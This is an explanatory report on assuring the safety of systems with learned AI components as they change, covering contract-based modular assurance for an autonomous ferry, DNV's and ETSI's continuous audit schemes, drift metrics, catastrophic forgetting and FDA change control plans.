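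People also have to write the limits down. The managers of BCOOLER's buildings could easily recognise a bad situation, but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the old controller broke them too. The engineers relaxed several during the trials. Every such change alters the safety argument, even if the model stays the same.

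The layer also needs a safe state that it can always reach in time. For the tank, this is a closed inlet, and the trip must act early enough to allow for the 20-second shut-off time. A data centre can't switch off its cooling, so its safe state is control by the old rules, which must cope with whatever temperatures the AI leaves. The limiter on NASA's NF-15B could hand over to a conventional controller only because the aircraft's damage was simulated.

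Christian Agrell, who directs DNV's AI research programme, argues for this kind of protection in *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failure"), a 2026 opinion article in Digi.no. He proposes independent monitoring, fixed limits that the AI can't cross and automatic intervention when something goes wrong. His example is an autonomous ship that misreads its surroundings and chooses a course that makes a collision more likely. But even if a monitor detects the mistake, there must be a safe action to take, and in a busy channel stopping may be as dangerous as carrying on.

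## Assuring an autonomous ferry part by part

A ferry's safety depends on where other boats are and what they do next, so it has no equivalent of the tank's trip line. The software that handles this has several parts, often from different companies, and each part will need updates. DNV, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) and Zeabuz, a Trondheim company that develops autonomous navigation for ferries, have tried to divide the safety argument into parts that match those of the software. An update to one part of the software should then require a new review of only the matching part of the argument.

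*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to collision avoidance on a passenger ferry. The project had first tried to write a single assurance case for the ferry's navigation. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that this was impractical because the argument needed too many steps with too many links between them, and the companies involved did not necessarily want to show one another all their details.

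### The ferry's components

The ferry crosses on a fixed route and keeps its distance from other boats by changing speed. Three systems and a person share the work:

- The *situational awareness* system uses sensors to estimate where the ferry and the obstacles are and how they are moving.
- The *motion planning and control system*, or planner, chooses the ferry's next target position, heading and speed, together called a setpoint.
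- The *dynamic positioning* system runs the thrusters to bring the ferry to that setpoint.
- The *responsible person* enters the route, a safe speed and the minimum distance to obstacles.

The planner has overall responsibility for avoiding collisions. Sensors and thrusters are never perfectly accurate, so its decisions have to allow for their errors.

The study specifies what each component must do but not how it works inside. The situational awareness system could use radar and hand-written rules, or a neural network that finds boats in camera images.

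### One unsafe speed command

To find out what each component must do, the team used *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a hazard method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. Instead of starting with a part that fails, STPA starts with a dangerous command and asks why a controller might give it, so it can also find accidents in which nothing is broken. It has four steps, which Glomsrud and colleagues adapted slightly:

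1. **Name the losses and hazards.** One loss would be an injury to someone in a small boat. The hazard that leads to it is the ferry coming closer than a safe minimum distance.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. On the ferry, the planner commands the dynamic positioning system and receives estimates from the situational awareness system.
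3. **Find the unsafe commands.** The planner might send no setpoint, a wrong position or heading, or a speed that is too high or too low.
4. **Find the causes of each unsafe command.** Each cause then leads to a requirement.

Suppose a kayak is crossing the route 30 m ahead, and the planner orders full speed when it should order a stop. The kayak is an invented example, but the study sorts the possible causes into the same four types:

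| Type of cause | Example | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the planner | Someone entered a minimum distance of 1 m when it should have been 10 m | The responsible person must enter a valid route and distance, and the planner may rely on them |
| The planner itself | Its software wrongly predicts that the kayak will turn back | The planner must choose safe setpoints, and engineers must analyse its inner parts separately |
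| Information about the surroundings or the ferry | The camera system places the kayak 5 m too far away | The situational awareness system must be accurate to an agreed limit, and the planner may rely on that limit |
| Carrying out the command | The planner orders a stop in time, but the thrusters slow the ferry less than expected | The dynamic positioning system must reach setpoints to an agreed accuracy, and the planner may rely on it |

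The last example differs slightly from the others because the planner's command would have been safe if the thrusters had performed as expected. The command still counts as unsafe under STPA, because a planner that accounted for how weakly the thrusters brake would have ordered the stop earlier.

Going too slowly can also be dangerous, for example if the ferry lingers in front of a larger ship, so the analysis has to consider the situation in which each command is given.

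### Contracts and refinements

In three of the four requirements, one component must provide something that another may rely on. An *assume-guarantee contract* records both sides by listing a component's assumptions about its surroundings and a guarantee that must hold whenever all the assumptions do. If an assumption is false, the component can behave dangerously without breaking its contract.

The ferry's contracts, slightly simplified, are:

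| Component | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ferry | About its surroundings, still to be identified | G1: keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles |
| Planner | A1: has a valid route and minimum distance<br>A2: receives all obstacle data to an agreed accuracy<br>A3: receives all data on the ferry's own motion to an agreed accuracy<br>A4: dynamic positioning brings the ferry to the desired state to an agreed accuracy | G1: takes responsibility for the ferry's G1<br>G2: provides a next setpoint that keeps the ferry safe, allowing for errors in sensing and positioning |
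| Situational awareness | A1: obstacles have the properties and behaviour expected at that location | G1: provides obstacle data to an agreed accuracy<br>G2: provides data on the ferry to an agreed accuracy |
| Dynamic positioning | A1: receives a setpoint | G1: brings the ferry to the desired state to an agreed accuracy |
| Responsible person | None listed | G1: enters a valid route and minimum distance |

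The contracts fit together only if each assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the surroundings. This link is called a *refinement*. For example, a guarantee that obstacle positions are accurate to 1.5 m refines an assumption that they are accurate to 2 m, but a guarantee of 3 m would be too weak.

A computer can check such links if engineers write them precisely enough. The table above uses ordinary words and gives no numbers, but *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the same team, presents contracts for a passenger ferry written in the language of Z3, a program that proves theorems automatically.

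### Retraining the perception model

The following numbers are illustrative. The ferry travels at 2 m per second and must stay at least 10 m from any obstacle. It slows by 0.1 m per second every second, so it needs 20 m to stop. The agreed accuracies are 2 m for an obstacle's position and 1 m for the ferry's own, and the ferry may overshoot its intended stopping point by 1 m. For a stationary kayak on the route, the planner must begin braking when the estimated distance is

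10 + 20 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 34 m.

The situational awareness system uses a neural network, and tests of the current version show position errors of up to 1.6 m. Engineers then retrain the network on new images. The largest error rises to 1.8 m, which is still within the agreed limit of 2 m.

Only the assurance module for situational awareness needs new evidence. Its engineers have to test the new version against the whole guarantee, which covers obstacles' speeds, headings and sizes as well as their positions. If that version passes, the planner's assumption still holds, and so does the argument that braking at 34 m is safe.

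This works because the planner's argument refers to the agreed 2 m, not the old model's 1.6 m. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) explain that an earlier version of the method allowed a system's guarantee to depend directly on a component's guarantee. If engineers replaced the component and the component's guarantee changed, they had to re-examine the system's entire argument. McGeorge and Glomsrud put an explicit assumption between the two guarantees. The system's argument starts from that assumption, and a separate module shows that the component's guarantee satisfies it. Engineers who replace the component must recheck that link, but if it still holds, they can leave the system's argument unchanged.

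The gap between 1.6 m and 2 m leaves room for later versions to vary. It also makes the ferry brake 0.4 m earlier than the current model requires. A wider gap would allow more updates without reopening the planner's argument, but the ferry would stop more often for boats it could safely have passed.

Suppose the retrained model's error rises to 5 m. The planner's assumption is then false, even though nobody has changed the planner. If the ferry still brakes at an estimated 34 m, the kayak might be only 28 m away, because its estimated position could be off by 5 m and the ferry's by 1 m. The ferry needs up to 21 m to stop, so it could end up 7 m from the kayak, 3 m less than the required minimum.

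McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 paper gives two ways to close such a gap. The supplier can improve the component until it meets the original assumption, or the companies can relax the assumption and adapt the system to it. Here, relaxing the assumption to 5 m moves the braking point to 37 m, and engineers must reassess the planner with the new distance.

The change may then require others. If the situational awareness system reports only obstacles that it estimates to be within 35 m, the planner cannot start braking at 37 m. The responsible person could lower the ferry's speed to 1.8 m per second, which shortens the stopping distance to 16.2 m and moves the braking point to 33.2 m. But each crossing would then take about 11 per cent longer, so a worse camera model could change the timetable. The contracts help engineers trace these changes but don't prevent them.

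### Guarantees for a component that learns

"Accurate to 2 m" is still too vague for a neural network, which will sometimes be wrong by more. Suppose the contract requires 99 per cent of position reports to be within 2 m. At ten reports a second, one report every ten seconds, on average, could be outside the limit. Isolated errors might do little harm, since the planner can compare successive reports. A network that misplaced the same kayak for ten seconds at a time could have the same error rate but be much more dangerous. The guarantee therefore has to cover how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

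One approach is to describe the worst output that the planner must tolerate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which assign a set of permitted outputs to each true state of the system. On the ferry, that set could be every position within 2 m of the kayak. Engineers then prove that the whole system stays safe for any output in the set. The proof applies only in conditions, perhaps daylight and clear weather, where they have shown that the network's outputs stay within the set.

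Accuracy also varies with conditions, so a single limit for all of them could be needlessly strict. *CUBICS* (2026) gives a learned component a separate contract for each situation. The contracts for the ferry's camera system might limit its error to 2 m in clear weather and 5 m in fog, and the planner would brake earlier in fog. However, the paper evaluates only individual components and leaves contracts between components for future work.

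If the network learned online, the planner's argument would still be valid, but earlier tests could no longer show that its assumption about obstacle positions was true. The ferry would have to check that assumption during each crossing, for example by comparing the camera's estimates with radar or with the positions that many ships broadcast by radio. Kayaks usually broadcast nothing and may be hard to see on radar, so the check could be least reliable for kayakers, who are among the most vulnerable people on the water.

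A check also takes time. If it needed three seconds to detect that the network's error had passed 2 m, the ferry would travel another 6 m, and the braking distance would have to include that. DNV researchers, three of whom also co-wrote the ferry study, conclude in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) that navigation systems that adapt in service may need continuous assessment. They also note that the European Union's rules on marine equipment require companies to consider design changes, but don't explicitly require new software tests.

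### Dependencies missing from the table

The method can confine a change only if the contracts include every dependency that matters. A contract table for the X-15 would probably have left out the electrical link between the experimental probe and the flight controller.

The ferry's table has a similar gap. It doesn't list any component that supplies resources to the others, although Glomsrud and colleagues' general model includes that type. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) say that the dynamic positioning system, including its power supply, had already been assured and had a good record, so the analysis could leave out its details, which saves a great deal of work. But suppose the cameras draw power from the same supply as the thrusters, and an emergency stop lowers the voltage enough to restart the camera computer. The ferry would be unable to detect the kayak while stopping to avoid it, even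 if both systems had passed their separate tests.

Two components can also interpret the same data differently, even when the data meet the agreed accuracy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* warns that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces between components don't preserve meaning. For example, an old model might report the nearest point of a boat's hull and a retrained one its centre. Both could be accurate to 2 m by their own definitions. If the planner still treated the reported position as the nearest point, it would place the hull of a 12 m boat lying lengthwise along the ferry's route 6 m too far away.

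Learning can create new dependencies too. Just as the cooling controller BCOOLER came to depend on a sensor's error, a planner trained alongside one camera model might come to rely on that model's usual errors. Replacing the camera model with a more accurate one could then make the planner perform worse, even though the new model would still meet the written contract.

McGeorge and Glomsrud's 2025 paper offers a partial reply. For each contract, engineers should ask whether the guarantee could fail even if all the assumptions were true. For each refinement, they should ask whether the guarantee or assumption on one side could be true while the assumption that depends on it was false. These questions can expose missing assumptions. For example, a loss of power is an obvious way the situational awareness system could fail with every listed assumption satisfied, so the team can add a contract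 for the power supply.

The answers still depend on what the engineers know. The paper says they also need a model of the real system that shows at least which parts can act and with what authority, because failures that arise from interactions are otherwise very hard to find. A footnote acknowledges that confidence in the completeness of the assumptions comes only from assuring the full system. So although engineers can assess one module separately, they can't know from that module alone that its list of assumptions is complete.

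When a part is updated, engineers therefore have to check both that the new version meets the old contract and whether it depends on anything the old version did not. For instance, a retrained network might need more computing power and delay another program on the same computer. If the new version has a new dependency, engineers have to revise the contracts before they can rely on them to limit the work.

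### How many encounters to simulate

The ferry study produced contracts and a plan for evidence but reports no simulation results. For lack of space, it also omits the steps for checking that no component needs more than another provides. The 2 m and 5 m examples depend on those steps, so the study does not demonstrate the method's main advantage, which is limiting the work needed after a change.

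Glomsrud and colleagues planned to test the planner mainly in simulation. They left open how to use a contract to decide which situations to test, how to turn the contract's guarantee into a measurable test result, and how to show that the simulator is realistic enough.

The number of possible situations grows quickly with each boat added. Suppose engineers describe each boat by two numbers for its position and one each for speed, heading and length, and try five values of each. One kayak gives 5⁵, or 3,125, situations. Adding a motorboat gives about 9.8 million, and then adding a cargo ship gives about 30.5 billion. If each simulation takes ten seconds and 1,000 computers share the work, simulating the kayak alone takes 31 seconds, the first two boats take 27 hours and all three take almost ten years. These figures leave out wind, current, visibility and sensor faults.

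Vasanthan and colleagues describe choosing which simulations to run, and how many, as a major obstacle. Tests have to cover situations likely to arise within months and some that might arise once in 100 years. Judging the results is also difficult, because the international rules for preventing collisions use deliberately flexible terms such as "safe speed" and "good seamanship". The researchers recommend that experienced people check individual cases and investigate odd results, even when software runs and scores most of the tests.

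Some requirements are straightforward to score automatically. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) writes requirements in a formal language for describing how measurements change over time. A requirement such as "the distance never falls below 10 m" gives a clear result for every simulation, but "good seamanship" is much harder to express that way.

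Software can also search for dangerous situations instead of trying every combination. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to steer several simulated ships to cause collisions with a ship that was trying to avoid them. They rewarded the AI for finding opportunities to intercept the ship and, to keep the traffic plausible, penalized it for abrupt changes of course. The AI needed no access to the inner workings of the systems under test, so companies could keep their software secret.

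This approach suits components that change, because testers could adapt the trained AI to another version of the collision-avoidance system instead of building a new search after every update. Sitorus and colleagues also test how the ship's systems behave together, because they consider tests of separate components limited evidence about the whole. But a search that finds no collision doesn't show how likely one is. An AI trained against the old version might also miss a weakness that only the new one has.

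### Trials and ferries in service

SIMPLEX, a research project on combining different kinds of simulation and testing, partly funded the ferry study. According to the Research Council of Norway, the project centres on Zeabuz's transport concept and NTNU's prototype ferry milliAmpere 2. No regulator appears to have published an approval of an updated ferry based on contracts of this kind, so the evidence from vessels is more about the components than the method.

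Some of the trials keep a person in control. DNV's *Autonomy for maritime safety* describes a test aboard Bastø VI, a ferry on the Oslo fjord, of a system that detects uncharted obstacles and warns the navigators. DNV used the project to help develop its rules for autonomous and remotely operated ships. If a new version of such a system misses a boat, the navigator may still see it, but one who has come to rely on the warnings may look out less carefully.

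Researchers have also tried vision-language models, which interpret images using knowledge learned from pictures and text. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes experiments on milliAmpere1, a 5 m prototype that normally travelled at 2 knots. A vision-language model is meant to recognise what a hazard means as well as where it is, so a contract for it would need more than a limit in metres. The contract might have to guarantee, for example, that the model recognises a diver's flag and that the planner keeps the ferry clear of the water around it.

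Japan's transport ministry approved the autonomous navigation system of the Olympia Dream Seto, a 500-passenger ferry, on 5 December 2025. According to The Japan News' *Autonomous Passenger Ship Connects Mainland with Remote Island in Seto Inland Sea* (2026), the ferry avoided ships placed in its way and docked itself during a demonstration five days later, while the captain only watched a monitor. Crew members stay on board for emergencies. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* reports that three manufacturers each developed a collision-avoidance function, then compared and improved the functions through trials. Contracts could help with such comparisons, because engineers could hold all three functions to the same assumptions and guarantees.

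Norway is introducing automation in stages on the Lavik–Oppedal route across the Sognefjord. When it announced the navigation contract, the supplier HAV Group (2024) said that four new ferries would start work in September 2026, cross and dock automatically in 2027, and navigate autonomously in 2028. Maritimt Magasin's *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* reports that all four have been delivered and that an onshore centre will handle control and monitoring.

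The operating contract for the route may also affect safety. *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* ("Does the captain step in when a self-driving ferry fails?"), an opinion article in Teknisk Ukeblad, says that at least 10 per cent of departures must initially run without human intervention, rising to 80 per cent towards 2034. An operator that falls too far short loses 12 million kroner, an amount that increases each year, and could lose up to 240 million in total. The article argues that crews would still take over in obvious danger but might hesitate when in doubt. It also recommends that crews often practise taking control, although each intervention counts against the operator.

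In the ferry study's table, the responsible person only has to enter a valid route and distance. If safety on the Lavik–Oppedal route also depends on operators taking over promptly, the contracts for that route would need to include that assumption, and assessors would have to consider whether the financial penalties make prompt takeovers less likely.

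## Repeating the assessment with every change

Contracts between components help engineers find which part of a safety argument an update affects. Someone still has to notice the change, start the review and decide whether the system can stay in use in the meantime. Two published schemes try to organise this work, and under both, the assessment repeats for as long as the system is in service. DNV released its recommended practice for AI-enabled systems in September 2023. ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises, published a specification for continuous auditing in January 2026.

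### DNV's principles and process

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (RP-0671, 2023) is a guide to building an assurance case and keeping it current. Hafver explains that the guide sets requirements for the assurance process, which then produces the requirements for a particular AI component.

Suppose a cargo ship has cameras and a neural network that spots small boats and reports them to an autonomous navigation system. DNV's six principles, listed by Operations Engineer, would apply to the ship roughly as follows:

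- Stakeholder focus: the team asks who the ship could affect and what matters to them. A kayaker needs the ship to see her, and the shipping company also wants to avoid needless stops.
- Evidence-based argumentation: the team links a claim, such as "the ship can navigate safely in fog", to tests and records that support it.
- Systems approach: the team studies the cameras, network, navigation system, crew and surroundings together, to find emergent behaviour.
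- Risk-based approach: most of the effort goes where uncertainty and possible harm are greatest, so fog gets more attention than a clear noon.
- Modularity: the camera supplier and the navigation supplier each assure their own part.
- Lifecycle perspective: the work continues after the ship enters service.

The process has four steps:

1. Define the assurance basis. The team describes the system, the stakeholders' interests and the first claims.
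2. Plan the assurance activities. It chooses how to support each claim, given the risks and the gaps in its knowledge.
3. Substantiate the claims. It gathers evidence from tests, simulations and monitoring.
4. Evaluate the risks. It decides whether the evidence justifies confidence in the claims, and changes the system if it doesn't.

The team then repeats the steps as the system changes. DNV said in 2023 that assurance has to happen continuously, or at least as often as those changes. The practice also covers how to calculate the effect of uncertainty about one component on a claim about the whole system, and how to judge the strength of the knowledge behind a claim. For example, a measured miss rate of 1 per cent is much stronger evidence after 10,000 encounters with boats than after 100.

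DNV's position paper of March 2026, also titled *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, keeps most of this. DNV summarises the approach as four foundations: a model of the entire system, a modular treatment of risk, claims linked to evidence, and assurance that continues as the AI changes. The main addition is a connection to *MLOps* (machine learning operations), the largely automated routine by which companies train, test, release and monitor models. DNV argues that existing assurance methods can manage the risks of AI, but only if companies combine them with such a routine.

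DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes how to do that. An MLOps team may be able to detect drift, retrain a model and return to an older version within hours without knowing which safety claims the change has affected. An assurance case that a different team wrote by hand before launch may describe a system that no longer exists. AssuranceOps sends test and monitoring results to the assurance case, and sends safety expectations back to the engineers. The team reopens the relevant part of the case when the system changes, a problem is detected or new evidence affects confidence in a claim. This makes the 2023 rule more practical, because the team responds to relevant events instead of reassessing everything on a fixed schedule.

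### ETSI's automated audit

Continuous auditing comes from finance, where software checks accounts throughout the year. *AuditMAI* (2024) reported that a lack of clear standards, requirements and tools made it hard to know how to do the same for AI. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure that turns requirements into numbers a computer can check, whereas DNV's scheme centres on an argument that people can examine.

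In the first stage, *scoping*, the company that provides the AI system lists the laws, standards, internal policies and customer demands that apply to it. If these conflict, the law comes first. In the next stage, *operationalisation*, the company breaks these requirements down. It identifies qualities such as accuracy and robustness and the risks to each, sets a measurable requirement for each risk, and then chooses a metric and a method of measuring it. The company also has to state how often to check each requirement and justify any pass mark by how people will use the system. It records all this in a file that the assessment software can read as its instructions.

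In each assessment cycle, software collects evidence such as logs, model weights, data samples and test results. It then compares the measurements with the thresholds and issues a report with an updated conformity status. If a check fails, the company takes corrective action, and a later cycle tests whether it worked. A cycle can start on a schedule or after an event such as drift, a drop in performance or a security anomaly. Every new model release also starts one.

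The provider defines the scope, chooses the metrics and runs the measurements, whoever does the auditing. In self-assessment, it also reviews the results and records its own conformity status. In a third-party assessment, it gives the report and evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. An accredited certification body can also issue what ETSI calls a "living certificate", which its computers could renew or revoke as new data arrive.

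ETSI's measurements concern the AI system itself, so they are more specific than a certificate for good management. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, does not certify the safety of a deployed system. A shipping company could have excellent procedures and still have a camera that can't see through fog. However, a good result on ETSI's measurements still depends on having chosen the right things to measure.

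### Salt on a ship's camera

Salt and wear slowly dull the cargo ship's forward camera. Nobody has changed the neural network, but its images now have less contrast than those it learned from. To detect this, the supplier could use the metric from one of ETSI's examples, the *population stability index*. Software sorts images into groups, compares each group's share of the live images with its share of the training images, and adds up

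(live share − training share) × ln(live share ÷ training share).

If the shares are identical, the index is zero. With invented figures for the ship, it comes to about 0.25:

| Image contrast | Training images | Live images | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Medium | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |

ETSI gives a common rule that values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 show major drift. Its example, a fictional company that forecasts retail demand, checks the index daily against a limit of 0.20. If the ship's supplier used the same limit, the two schemes might proceed like this:

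| When | ETSI's audit | DNV's AssuranceOps |
|---|---|---|
| Before service | The supplier chooses the index, the limit and the daily check. An outside auditor, if there is one, reviews these choices. | The suppliers and shipowner agree the claim that the ship can navigate safely in fog, and what the cameras must deliver for this to be true. |
| Every day | Software calculates the index and updates the conformity status. | Monitoring software sends the index to the assurance case. |
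| The index passes 0.20 | Software reports a non-conformity. The supplier sets a corrective action and a deadline. | The alert reopens the fog claim. Engineers work out how far away the ship can still detect a kayak and whether it can stop in time. |
| During the repair | The supplier cleans the lens or retrains the network. | The shipowner may also limit the ship's speed in fog. The suppliers gather new evidence for the affected modules. |
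| Afterwards | Another cycle checks the index and the other metrics. | The team decides whether the new evidence justifies lifting the speed limit. |

The two schemes could work together, since ETSI's audit produces a prompt warning and DNV's process is better suited to working out what that warning means for the ship. The index might rise because the ship has sailed from a Norwegian winter into Mediterranean sun, so a high index doesn't prove that the camera is worse.

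The choice of repair matters too. In ETSI's retail example, the index reaches 0.27 and stays above the limit for three days. The report of 7 August records a temporary non-conformity and plans to retrain the model on recent data by 15 August, but doesn't mention taking the model out of use before then. A warehouse can tolerate eight days of poor forecasts, but a ship would need an immediate restriction. Retraining on dull images could also teach the network to rely on a dirty lens, as BCOOLER learned to rely on a faulty temperature sensor. Cleaning the lens later would then be another change to assess.

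### Catastrophic forgetting

Even well-chosen retraining can make a network lose abilities it gained from older data, a failure called *catastrophic forgetting*. This can happen because the network uses the same weights for old and new situations, and training adjusts them to reduce errors only on the examples it receives. After several weeks of retraining on foggy images, the ship's network might detect boats better in fog but miss them at night.

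*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that researchers at the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center designed to prevent such losses. They wanted eventually to use it to track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Each of its networks had a reserved set of weights and an active set that learned from new data. The active weights could replace the reserved ones only if they met the safety and performance standards and the reserved weights either failed them or performed worse. The designers could also require a person to approve the replacement. A monitor kept a set of test data to check for forgetting, and could alert users, trigger retraining or shut the system down.

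Goodman and colleagues tested parts of the design on small images of digits, rotated by different angles. In one experiment, they trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and usually does this badly when the input is unfamiliar. They trained it on four different ranges of angles and ran each trial ten times. Its reproduction error rose as the images moved away from the angles it had learned, so the error could be used to detect drift.

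In another experiment, the researchers trained one digit classifier on 80 images rotated by 0 to 10 degrees, with another 20 for validation. It was 100 per cent accurate on 1,000 images rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but 22 per cent accurate at 90 to 120 degrees. Guessing among the ten digits would be about 10 per cent accurate.

The researchers then let a group of networks retrain as the images changed, starting from angles of 0 to 20 degrees. When the images turned by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, where the angles increased by 5 to 20 degrees at each step, retraining kept accuracy higher well outside the original range, provided the system also replaced its old training data quickly. Goodman and colleagues attribute the different results to how fast the images changed. But the stated rates of change in the two sets of trials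 overlap, and each result is an average of only three runs, so something else may have contributed.

The published results also omit the retrained networks' accuracy at the original angles, which would show how much they had forgotten. The researchers left the experiments on predicting and certifying future performance for later. A more recent method from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues addresses forgetting more directly by restricting updates to parameter regions that preserve average performance on the original task.

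The Navy design suggests a compromise for systems that learn on board, in which one copy learns while a separate copy stays in control. This turns online learning into frequent retraining with an automatic release test, which both DNV's and ETSI's schemes can handle. However, the machine can't respond to a new situation until the learning copy has passed the test.

### What an hourly audit can check

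If the copy in control learns online, neither scheme can assess every version. The imagined compressor's software, which changes its weights every 10 milliseconds, would go through 360,000 versions between hourly audits. ETSI requires an assessment whenever the provider deploys a new model, but an online learner produces new versions without any deployment.

The audit can still check how the machine behaved during the past hour and whether fixed limits held. For the compressor, it could check the flow records for signs of surge, confirm that every weight stayed within its permitted range, and check that the trip passed its latest test. The machine has to enforce the limits itself, at the speed of the control loop, and the audit confirms afterwards that they held. This confirmation supports only what the limits guarantee. NASA's software kept every network weight on the NF-15B within a fixed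 limit, so an audit of those limits would have passed the network on the flights where it made the aircraft oscillate.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise assigns immediate protection to onboard runtime assurance. Regular audits would then check that this protection still works and look for slower changes that its designers did not expect.

### Late alarms and rare failures

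At the specification's launch, ETSI (2026) said that providers and auditors could use it to detect non-conformities in real time. Software can do this for a quantity it measures directly, such as the ship's speed in fog, if it checks continuously. With an hourly check, a ship travelling at 10 knots could cover 18.5 km before anyone learned that it had broken the limit.

Checking more often does little to reveal a rise in a failure rate. Suppose the ship meets 20 small boats a day, and drift raises the chance of missing one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. By the same calculation as the rule of three, the ship would need about 300 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one miss. That would take 15 days, during which an hourly audit would run 360 times. More frequent audits don't produce more encounters, and the first evidence of danger might be a collision.

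The audit also needs a way to identify missed detections, because a kayak that the cameras miss won't appear in their log. Goodman and colleagues note that a system cannot directly measure its accuracy on live data, so they used measures of the networks' confidence instead. These correlated with accuracy in their experiments, but a network can be confident and wrong. Comparing the log with radar or the crew's observations would give stronger evidence when the radar or crew can detect the boat.

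Drift metrics can also miss rare dangers because they give most weight to common conditions. Suppose images taken in dense fog through a damaged lens made up 0.1 per cent of the training data and now make up 1 per cent of the live data. This tenfold increase adds about 0.02 to the stability index, a tenth of the amount needed to pass the 0.20 limit. The ship could stay within the limit every day while meeting the most dangerous conditions ten times as often as they appeared in the training data.

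A limit may also be loose because the measurement is unreliable. ETSI's other worked example is a customer-support assistant that might reveal personal data. The fictional provider allows detected leaks in up to 0.5 per cent of outputs and log entries, partly because its detection tools raise false alarms, so a measured rate of 0.3 per cent conforms. If a system were allowed to miss the same share of boats, people could die. ETSI's rules also exclude any risk that the company has decided to accept, so known risks may remain even when the report is clean.

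ETSI requires companies to justify their thresholds, document measurement uncertainty and revise both in light of earlier results. It also expects more detailed European standards to supply test methods and limits. DNV's risk-based principle would direct extra effort to fog even if fog were rare. These approaches are sensible, but they depend on people recognising the danger before they choose the metrics.

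*R-BED* (2026) proposes dividing the work among four activities: reviews on fixed dates, continuous monitoring, scheduled challenges, and reassessment after particular events. Scheduled challenges seem the most useful for rare failures. The ship's supplier could regularly run the current network on thousands of recorded encounters in fog, instead of waiting for them to happen at sea. This requires good recordings and tests only the network. *R-BED* calls its thresholds illustrative and the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring a hypothesis.

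Other researchers are studying how much confidence a period of monitoring should add. *CUBICS* notes that monitors usually report whether a system has broken a constraint but don't estimate how likely a failure is. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) attach a confidence value to claims in a safety case. The value rises gradually during periods without a violation and drops promptly when one occurs. They tested the method in simulation, on a driving function that detects traffic cones at roadworks.

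They chose a quick response to danger over exact statistical updating, so their values are better suited to deciding when to restrict a system than to estimating its failure rate. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) tries to connect the stages by combining design-time proofs, monitoring and structured updates in one process, so that the assurance case changes along with the system.

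### Evidence from users, and DNV's interest

Neither DNV nor ETSI appears to have published results from an industrial user of its scheme. DNV said in March 2026 that it was already working with companies, but gave no figures. There is therefore no public evidence yet that either scheme prevents accidents or catches dangerous changes earlier than an ordinary maintenance programme. Hafver's slides of November 2025 list limited experience and knowledge among the challenges of assuring AI. McGeorge and Glomsrud, both of DNV, say their modular risk concept is meant to extend the practice and make it easier to apply.

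DNV mentions that its practice is in the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The portfolio states that inclusion is not a government endorsement, so being listed is little evidence that the practice is effective.

DNV also stands to gain financially, because a company that buys a certificate every five years might instead pay for assessments throughout the life of its system. Under "Market potential" on its *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* web page, DNV predicts that better assurance tools will almost certainly create opportunities for assurance services. DNV's investment arm also funds start-ups that work on trust in AI, according to DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance*.

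That article claims, without giving a source, that 95 per cent of industrial AI pilots fail because companies can't trust them to scale safely. According to Offshore Engineer, DNV's paper on energy networks claims only that concerns about data quality, governance and model behaviour slow the move beyond pilots.

In its defence, DNV argues that modular assurance can save customers money because they reassess only the affected parts instead of recertifying the whole system. It offers the practice free to registered users, and any organisation may apply it without hiring DNV. The case for monitoring doesn't depend on DNV either, since ETSI, a not-for-profit body with more than 900 member organisations, also supports it, and the aviation regulators want developers to monitor frozen models in service. Whether DNV's particular process is worth its cost remains unproven, and the best test would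 be a study by someone who doesn't sell assurance.

ETSI's scheme has its own conflict of interest when providers assess themselves. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), an article that ETSI cites, called for stronger safeguards around internal checks under the European Union's proposed AI law. An outside auditor helps, but has to work largely with evidence that the provider collects. For the living certificate, ETSI makes the provider liable for the integrity of that evidence and the certification body liable for carrying out the agreed assessment correctly. Even if both fully meet these duties, the ship could still hit a kayak if nobody measured what its cameras miss in fog.

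## Medical devices with changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, lets manufacturers seek approval for future updates when they apply for the device itself. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make updates that follow it without applying again. Aviation regulators accept only frozen models, but the FDA is willing in principle to consider plans for devices that keep learning in use.

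### An application for every version

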